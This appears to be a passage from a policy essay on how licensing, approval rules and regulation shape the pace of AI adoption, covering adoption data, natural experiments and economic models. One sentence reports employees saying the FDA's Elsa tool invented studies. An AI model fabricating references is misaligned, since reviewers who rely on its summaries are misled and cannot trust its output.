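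The Brookings researchers estimated that only 23 per cent of the wages paid for visual tasks went to work that was worth automating. Their estimate covers image-recognition systems, which needed expensive training for each new use. A small firm can now subscribe to a general chatbot for a few dollars a month, so fitting AI to a task costs much less than it did then. There is still some cost, particularly for an agent that must work with a firm's own accounts and customer records.

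These differences could easily hide a large effect of regulation. Suppose that, without regulation, large firms would use AI in 50 per cent of cases and small ones in 15 per cent, whatever their industry. Regulation then cuts both figures by a fifth in finance, to 40 and 12 per cent. If 70 per cent of finance workers and 20 per cent of construction workers are in large firms, the share of workers whose employer uses AI is

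$$0.7\times 40\%+0.3\times 12\%=31.6\%$$

in finance, and

$$0.2\times 50\%+0.8\times 15\%=22\%$$

in construction. Finance would be almost ten points ahead even though regulation had removed a fifth of its adoption.

Regulation can also create work for AI. Banks, unlike builders, need compliance departments to screen customers for money laundering, watch for suspicious payments and report to regulators. Software does much of this more cheaply than people do.

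### Permission applies to tasks, not industries

Although Klarna is a licensed bank supervised in Sweden, it moved most of its customer service chats to an AI within a month. Its licence governs lending and deposits, and doesn't require a person to answer customers' questions about matters such as late parcels.

In most industries that look regulated, only some uses of AI need approval. A bank employee can use a chatbot to summarise a report without approval, but a bank that wants a new model to decide who gets a loan faces many more requirements. American regulators told banks in 2011 to have models independently validated, and anti-discrimination law requires lenders to give people reasons for a refusal. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI don't distinguish between these two uses.

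When the Bank of England and the FCA asked financial firms what their AI was allowed to do, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55 per cent of uses, but fully autonomous decisions in only 2 per cent. They rated 62 per cent of uses as low in importance and 16 per cent as high. Finance therefore adopted AI early and mostly kept people in charge of important decisions. Firms' own caution would produce much the same result as regulation. The rules that firms most often said held them back were on data protection, which apply to every industry.

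Software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes generally doesn't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration, although the doctor must still approve each note. The Permanente Medical Group in California gave its staff such a tool in October 2023, and within ten weeks 3,442 of its doctors had used it in about 303,000 consultations.

Software that diagnoses disease does need the agency's permission. In April 2018 the agency authorised the first system to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) found only 15,097 claims for this kind of test up to the middle of 2023. That five-year total is about a twentieth of the number of times a single medical group used the note-taker in ten weeks.

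The claims data leave out some patients, and the eye test needs a special camera and a trained operator, while the note-taker needs only a phone. Still, the comparison suggests that permission was not the main obstacle. The eye test had its one-time permission from the start of those five years, and its diagnoses didn't need a doctor's signature, whereas a doctor had to sign every note the note-taker produced. But for much of that time clinics had no reliable way to get paid for the eye test, since American insurers had no dedicated billing code for it until 2021.

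The note-taker also shows why requiring sign-off on each case sometimes barely slows adoption. Doctors already had to write and sign a note for every patient, so the AI took over the writing and doctors kept signing as before.

### Studies that come closer to cause

Few studies of AI compare similar people or firms under different rules.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was the clearest natural experiment. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made much more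 use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

This result is fragile. It seems to show that the ban had a large effect, which lasted two days because people found a way around it. But in a later version of the study, with over 36,000 programmers, the same researchers found that the output of less experienced Italians briefly rose, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. The study also can't show how much a ban would reduce output now, because ChatGPT was only four months old and much worse at programming than today's agents. An individual can evade a block in minutes, whereas a hospital that did so would risk its licence.

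Older studies of data rules find moderate, longer-lasting effects. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) compares American states with different laws on what hospitals may disclose about patients. It finds that laws restricting disclosure reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by about a quarter. Miller and Tucker attribute this mainly to the fact that hospitals gain less from a system when they can't easily exchange records. But states that pass strict privacy laws may also differ in other ways that affect hospitals, and the study could only partly adjust for this.

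*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) uses records from a large cloud computing company to study the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2018 privacy law. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than comparable American firms. The firms were all customers of one company, and other events in Europe during those two years may have contributed to the difference. But the study measured what firms did, which is better evidence than what managers say they would do.

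Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb ran an experiment with more than a thousand American managers. They showed some of them information about possible AI regulation, then asked about their plans. Those who had read about regulation intended to adopt less AI and to spend more on developing a strategy for it. The managers answered just after being reminded of regulation, so they may behave differently a year later.

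All these rules restrict data or access. None requires a person to approve each case or gives a licensed profession control over a task.

The best study of how permission affects AI use is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, programmers, lawyers and teachers. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, 83 per cent had used them, compared with 47 per cent of other workers. Firms that encourage AI probably also employ keener staff, so encouragement may not explain the whole 36-point difference. But nearly half of the workers who weren't encouraged had still used chatbots, which suggests that a lack of encouragement slows adoption much less than a legal prohibition would.

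The researchers also linked the survey to official records of pay and hours. They found no effect of chatbots on either and could rule out an average effect of more than 1 per cent. By late 2024, little had changed even at firms that had given every permission they could.

Arizona and Utah made opposite decisions on who may own a law firm, which is closer to an approval requirement, but nobody has measured how much AI the firms in each state use. Utah's prescribing pilots could provide a better comparison. When Doctronic moves a group of medicines from doctor approval before a renewal is issued to doctor review afterwards, the software and the kind of patient stay the same and only the timing of the doctor's check changes. The state would then have before-and-after figures on waiting times, errors and the number of renewals. It could make the comparison much stronger by choosing at random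 which medicines move first.

### Citadel's indicators since February

Flight of Citadel Securities used several indicators in a reply to Citrini to argue that AI was not about to displace office workers, but some were weak from the start. The reply cited an 11 per cent rise in job advertisements for software engineers, which recovered only a small part of an earlier fall, because in 2025 advertisements had been roughly a third below their pre-pandemic level. The number of advertisements also doesn't show whether firms want graduates or people with ten years' experience.

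The unemployment rate, which Flight put at 4.28 per cent, is too broad a measure to show early job losses from AI. If AI put a million Americans out of work and none of them found another job, the rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, and an ordinary slowdown could cause the same rise.

Employers' direct answers support Flight better. Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the past six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it, 2.0 per cent said AI had decreased it and 95.7 per cent said there had been no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms were using AI. But a firm that stopped hiring graduates might still answer "no change", and a few very large employers could cut many jobs without changing these percentages.

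Allen reports, from the same survey Flight used, that 12 per cent of workers in November 2025 had used generative AI every working day of the previous week, up from 9.1 per cent a year earlier. That is growth of 32 per cent, about the same as for any use at work, and at that rate daily use would double every two and a half years. Flight put most weight on this share because it seemed stable. Flight was right that growth wasn't accelerating, but the share was still rising.

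The Census Bureau's newer figures on firms do show an acceleration. The share using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 19.8 per cent at the start of May 2026, about 0.45 points a month. By the start of October it had reached 24.6 per cent, a rise of nearly a point a month. Single readings of a fortnightly survey are noisy, and one summer is too short to establish a trend. Faster growth is also consistent with Flight's account of how technologies spread, because an S-curve is steep in the middle.

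AI adoption is still growing far more slowly than the technology is improving. Between November and October, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown almost eightfold, while the share of American firms using AI grew by 42 per cent.

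## How the limits are loosened, avoided or tightened

Approval requirements change too. Governments suspend, override or postpone them, regulators look for quicker ways to approve things, and companies and customers find ways round them. Legislators also add new ones.

### Sandboxes and pre-emption

Utah's prescribing pilots run in a regulatory sandbox. Britain's FCA opened one of the first such schemes in 2016, for new financial products. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in the first year. Tests generally lasted six months. In October 2017 the FCA reported that about 90 per cent of the firms that had finished testing in the first group were preparing a wider launch. But the FCA had picked promising firms, so many might have launched anyway.

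The FCA could relax only its own rules, not those set by Parliament or the EU. It also couldn't make banks cooperate, and some firms accepted into its sandbox struggled to open a bank account. The biggest limitation is that a sandbox leaves the rule in place for everyone outside it. A firm whose test succeeds usually still needs a full licence, and its competitors have to apply for their own places.

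Pre-emption can free a whole industry from state or local rules at once, as when Texas stopped its cities from regulating driverless cars. In May 2025 House Republicans put a clause in their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the clause, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

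President Trump tried again on 11 December 2025, using an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the federal government has to win each case or persuade Congress to act.

Even the ten-year ban would have left many approval requirements in place. It exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, probably including those against practising medicine or law without a licence.

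### Europe postpones its own rules

The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties from 2 August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. The supplier has to document the risks and design the system so that a person can oversee it, and the organisation using it has to assign someone competent to do so.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. The Commission wanted the start date to depend partly on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that talks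 failed on 29 April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May, after nine hours. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls "the very last minute".

The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. For AI used as a safety component in a product, it is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

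The postponement took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, about a fifth of the time the AI Act had taken. That is fast for the EU, but the politicians agreed on little beyond the delay. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating them as a broad pause. Makers of machinery won a lasting exemption from having to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules, after the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for it. But the same amendments banned some more uses of AI.

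The delay to the EU's AI Act mainly gives employers and lenders another 16 months before they must put a person in charge of the system. Few companies were waiting for an official's permission, because the Act lets most suppliers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the timetable, the law will take full effect in 2028.

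### Regulators with AI of their own

If AI speeds up applications, it might also speed up approvals. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of home solar panels in California. The company Symbium has translated parts of the state's permitting rules into a form that software can apply, and in 2025 the city of Bakersfield introduced an instant permit system. The software checks a proposed installation against the rules, and if it complies, the installer gets the permit at once.

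Bakersfield could do this because the rules for an ordinary home system are precise. A 2022 California law had also required larger cities to offer automatic permits, so legislators had already agreed that no official needed to read each application. A person still reviews unusual designs, and an inspector still visits the house.

In July 2025 Virginia's governor ordered a pilot in which AI agents search the state's regulations for contradictions, repetition and rules that could be simpler. It would be easy to give AI too much credit for the state's cuts, because a campaign that began in 2022 had already cut or simplified more than a quarter of its regulatory requirements by then. Chaudhri and colleagues acknowledge that much of the reported reduction came before the AI. The software can suggest repealing a rule, but officials still have to repeal it through the usual procedure.

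In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI tool called Elsa to summarise reports of side effects and help with reviews. Within two months, some employees told CNN that Elsa invented studies. A reviewer who has to check every reference may save little time, like the doctors and lawyers who check AI drafts.

Better software also doesn't change a regulator's reasons for caution. As Chaudhri and colleagues point out, an agency gets more blame for allowing something that causes visible harm than for delaying something useful, because hardly anyone notices that a product arrived two years late. One remedy is a "shot clock", a rule that an application is approved automatically if the agency hasn't decided by a deadline. Software can track the deadline, but a legislature usually has to make it legally binding, as Congress did for foreign stablecoin issuers.

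### Entering first, as Uber did

Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010 without asking the city for a taxi licence. That October, the city and the California Public Utilities Commission told the company, then called UberCab, to stop. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Uber and rivals such as Lyft later started paying people to carry passengers in their own cars. In September 2013, 35 months after the first order to stop, the commission created a new kind of licence for these companies.

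Uber gained passengers and drivers who would have been angry to lose the service. By 2017, nearly every state had passed a law for ride-hailing companies, and many of these laws overrode stricter city rules. When voters in Austin, Texas, upheld fingerprint checks for drivers in May 2016, Uber and Lyft left the city. They returned a year later, after the state overrode the rule.

European authorities were less accommodating to Uber. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2017 that Uber was a transport service, which left each country free to require licences. Uber now has to use licensed drivers in much of Europe.

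Uber tried the same approach with self-driving cars, but it failed. On 14 December 2016 the company began carrying passengers in them in San Francisco, with a person behind the wheel but no state testing permit. A week later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles cancelled the registrations of all 16 cars. Officials could more easily stop 16 registered test vehicles than thousands of people driving strangers around in their own cars.

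A start-up that sells AI legal advice is more like the 16 cars, because it has a name, an address and a bank account, and a single court order can stop it. Few investors would fund three years of open defiance if the founders risked prosecution for practising law without a licence.

### Leaving the professional for a chatbot

A general chatbot avoids the need for approval because its maker doesn't claim to offer a licensed service. OpenAI needed no medical board's approval to release ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though people could ask it about their symptoms from the first day. In January 2026, OpenAI said more than 40 million people a day were asking it about health. Doctronic, which did get permission, completed fewer than 600 prescription renewals in its first nine months.

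ChatGPT can explain a rash and name the cream that usually treats it, but if the cream needs a prescription, the patient still has to find somebody who is allowed to write one. This requirement stops patients from replacing doctors with ChatGPT altogether, though a patient who uses it may need a shorter appointment, or none if a product sold without a prescription will do.

People can go further on their own in court, because the law lets them represent themselves. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of federal plaintiffs without a lawyer rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and this right may be the reason.

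People who switch to a chatbot lose some protection. A patient who gets bad advice from a doctor can complain to a licensing board and sue, while a chatbot's user may have nobody to hold responsible. OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use its products to provide tailored medical or legal advice without involving a licensed professional, but ChatGPT still answers such questions. A strict rule for licensed services can therefore lead people to use something with fewer safeguards, especially if they couldn't afford the licensed service.

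### New laws that require a person

Some legislatures have responded to AI by reserving decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect on 1 January 2025, less than a year after its introduction. Under the Act, a health insurer can't let software alone refuse or delay care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision. In 2025 Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits on AI in insurance denials.

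These laws mostly slow refusals. Insurers can generally keep using software to approve straightforward requests, and patients who are approved quickly have no reason to want human sign-off.

A signature protects the other patients only if the doctor reads carefully. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's Act requires the decision to take account of the patient's own medical history, which is hard to do in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum time.

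Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with some conditions, for tasks such as keeping notes, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. Neither law stops people from talking to a general chatbot about their anxiety. The laws mostly affect companies that built products specifically for therapy, some of which may have taken more care than the makers of general chatbots.

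More such laws seem likely. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. The question was about development in general, so someone who answered "too fast" might still welcome a particular use of AI, such as getting a prescription more quickly. But a politician who proposes a new safeguard will find many voters who share the concern behind it.

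Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly, and Transformer thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Flight's prediction that democracies would respond to AI with new restrictions looks more likely to be right than it did in February, although there has been no mass unemployment to prompt them.

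### Is the total rising or falling?

Nobody keeps a count of approval requirements that affect AI, and general counts of regulation are easy to manipulate. The Trump administration has claimed 129 deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* found that 428 of the 646 deregulatory actions were guidance documents, policy letters and internal papers, which leaves 218 that might have changed a regulation. The ratio also compared all deregulatory actions with only the "significant" new regulations, which must have numbered about five.

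An honest count of rules wouldn't show whether the limits have loosened or tightened either. In The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (2018), the law professor Jodi Short points out that a count gives the same weight to a rule requiring mine operators to put their correct phone number on a form and a rule requiring them to protect their workers with elaborate safety procedures. Suppose a state passes three laws on insurance denials and repeals one that makes a doctor sign every prescription renewal. The state has two more rules than before, but AI can now do far more work without a signature.

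The number of rules that require a human decision is probably rising, at least in the US. States have added several since 2024, and legislatures seldom repeal old ones. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of "accumulating veto points" for the American government's difficulty in getting things done.

The share of work these rules hold back is probably falling, though. Robotaxis have permission in far more places than they did two years ago, and chatbots have taken over many conversations that once required a professional. The new laws cover narrower matters. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it could soon be wrong, because Europe's postponed duties begin in December 2027 and one federal law could affect more work than all the state laws so far.

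### When is it worth going slowly?

Economists have built several models of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how people learn whether the technology is dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone reveals the danger. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology once

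$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is what the industry gains this year by using the new technology, which produces αQ<sub>N</sub>, instead of the old one, which produces Q<sub>O</sub>. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and the industry is stuck. The brackets contain what it would then lose for ever, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage (δ) exceeds what the new technology still produces. The old technology improves at a rate g<sub>O</sub> and the new one at g<sub>N</sub>, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

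In the paper's example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and half the industries using the technology can't go back. The product of these three figures, μλη, is 0.5 per cent a year at the start. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output.

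With these numbers, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's power. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that grows at 2.6 per cent a year is as bad as 71 years of damage at today's level, compared with 500 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

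By the same formula, the safest industries, where damage would only cancel out what the technology produces, should start after about 18 years with the slower technology and 9 with the faster one. Faster progress is therefore a reason to start sooner where mistakes are tolerable and later where they aren't.

The exact dates are not very reliable. The 500 comes from dividing by the small gap between 3.8 and 4 per cent, and a discount rate of 5 per cent instead of 4 would reduce it to 83. The example also assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so adopting early brings little gain.

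In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early if other people bear part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this, but setting it requires a lot of information. A simpler policy lets low-risk industries adopt the technology freely and bars high-risk ones from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though it covers whole industries rather than a few chosen firms. They see a similar idea in the EU's AI Act, which puts most of its duties on high-risk uses.

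### Learning by using it

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning. In the model, people can discover the harm only by using AI, and the more people use it, the more likely they are to notice the harm.

Suppose AI brings a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage worth 3 in each. People value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. If they had no way to learn whether AI is harmful, they should use it only when the chance of harm is below one in three.

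At a 40 per cent chance of harm, using AI in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But there is a 60 per cent chance that it proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.54 in advance. If it proves harmful, people stop. Trying it is therefore worth 0.34 on average, despite the expected loss in the first period. If people can't stop, the answer changes:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use, no learning | Learning by use, can stop | Learning by use, can't stop |
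|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(These figures follow from the model's payoffs. Two of the formulas printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain errors and would give different answers.)

When people can't reverse the decision to use AI, the chance to learn more makes an optimist more careful and can make a mild pessimist more willing to use it. The optimist, at 30 per cent, holds back 41 per cent of use in case bad news arrives. The pessimist, at 35 per cent, who would otherwise have refused AI altogether, uses some of it to find out more.

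Which model fits better depends on what the AI is used for. Laboratory tests can show whether software reads a scan correctly. But as Gans notes, they can't easily show how schools will change once every pupil has a chatbot, because that depends on how teachers and pupils respond to each other. Leaving an application for approval unread in a queue is much easier to defend in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where information arrives with time alone, than in Gans's, where people learn nothing until someone uses the product.

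Staged permission lies between the two. It lets a regulator learn from real use while few people are exposed. But a small first stage can't rule out rare faults, no matter how long it lasts.

### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by expanding its use and as time passes. The company decides how far to scale up and can't later scale down. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to society or gains more from success.

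The regulator in this model doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants, so it chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. That policy is a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax.

The cap works because a company that stands to gain more than society does, or to lose less, will probably go slower than the limit only if it has learned something worrying, in which case society should want it to slow down too. A tax on every step could also discourage useful expansion. In a version of the model with a finite number of technology levels, the moving cap is the only one of the policies with the best worst-case result that the regulator would never want to abandon halfway.

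Waymo's area-by-area permits and the limits on patients in Utah's pilots are rough examples of caps that can change as the evidence improves. A permanent rule that a doctor must sign every prescription doesn't allow for that change.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how high the cap should be. They also assume the regulator can adjust it as soon as the evidence changes, but real governments are much slower. The EU took 250 days just to change some dates. At METR's latest doubling rate, the length of task AI can complete grows nearly fivefold in that time.

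All three models treat slower adoption as a way to limit the harm. In their Knight essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a criminal who uses AI doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt it. A rule that makes hospitals wait for approval doesn't slow people who attack hospitals' computers, and it may slow the hospitals' defences. Going slowly helps against this kind of harm only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on protecting targets like hospitals than restrict which models companies may release, partly because they expect freely available models to catch up with the best ones within months.

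### What regulation costs

In the best-known estimate of the cost of regulation, Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto calculated that the build-up of federal rules since 1980 had slowed American growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. If the rules had stayed at their 1980 level, the economy would have been nearly 25 per cent larger by 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion. This yearly loss of growth would be larger than the 0.6 points that the new technology adds in Acemoglu and Lensman's slower example.

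The estimate depends on RegData, a database that McLaughlin helped to create. It measures how heavily the government regulates an industry by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in the relevant federal regulations. The researchers estimated how investment in each industry changed as the count rose, then simulated an economy in which the count had never risen. Chaudhri and colleagues cite the result with approval, but their group includes McLaughlin, so this isn't independent support.

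Critics object to both the counting and the model. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Study Brings Trickle Down Illogic to Regulatory Costs Estimates* argues that the study leaves out the benefits of regulation. The centre campaigns for stronger regulation, but it is right that a count of "shall" and "must" barely captures benefits such as cleaner air and fewer deaths at work. The Regulatory Review adds that such counts include rules that bind only the government, and even sentences telling companies they need not do something.

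In Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*, the economist Menzie Chinn makes a more technical criticism of the 2016 working paper. The real economy doesn't fall below the simulation's range of uncertainty until 2008, 28 years after the simulation starts and during a severe recession. Chinn suspected that the model had failed to capture the recession and that the recession's effects were wrongly attributed to regulation as a result. A journal published the study in 2020 after peer review, but that doesn't make word counts a better measure of the cost of regulation.

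Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok had used RegData to look for a related effect of regulation, a decline in dynamism (the rate at which firms start up and workers change jobs). They found no relationship between how heavily an industry was regulated and how much dynamism it had lost, though they had expected the most regulated industries to have lost the most. Slower growth and lower dynamism are different, but a regulatory burden large enough to reduce the country's output by a quarter ought to have had some detectable effect on dynamism.

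Even if the estimate were sound, it would be weak evidence about AI and approvals. The 0.8 points cover federal regulations of every kind, most of which don't require anyone to get approval. They leave out state licences for doctors and lawyers, city taxi rules, and union contracts, which together account for many of the approvals AI companies have to wait for.
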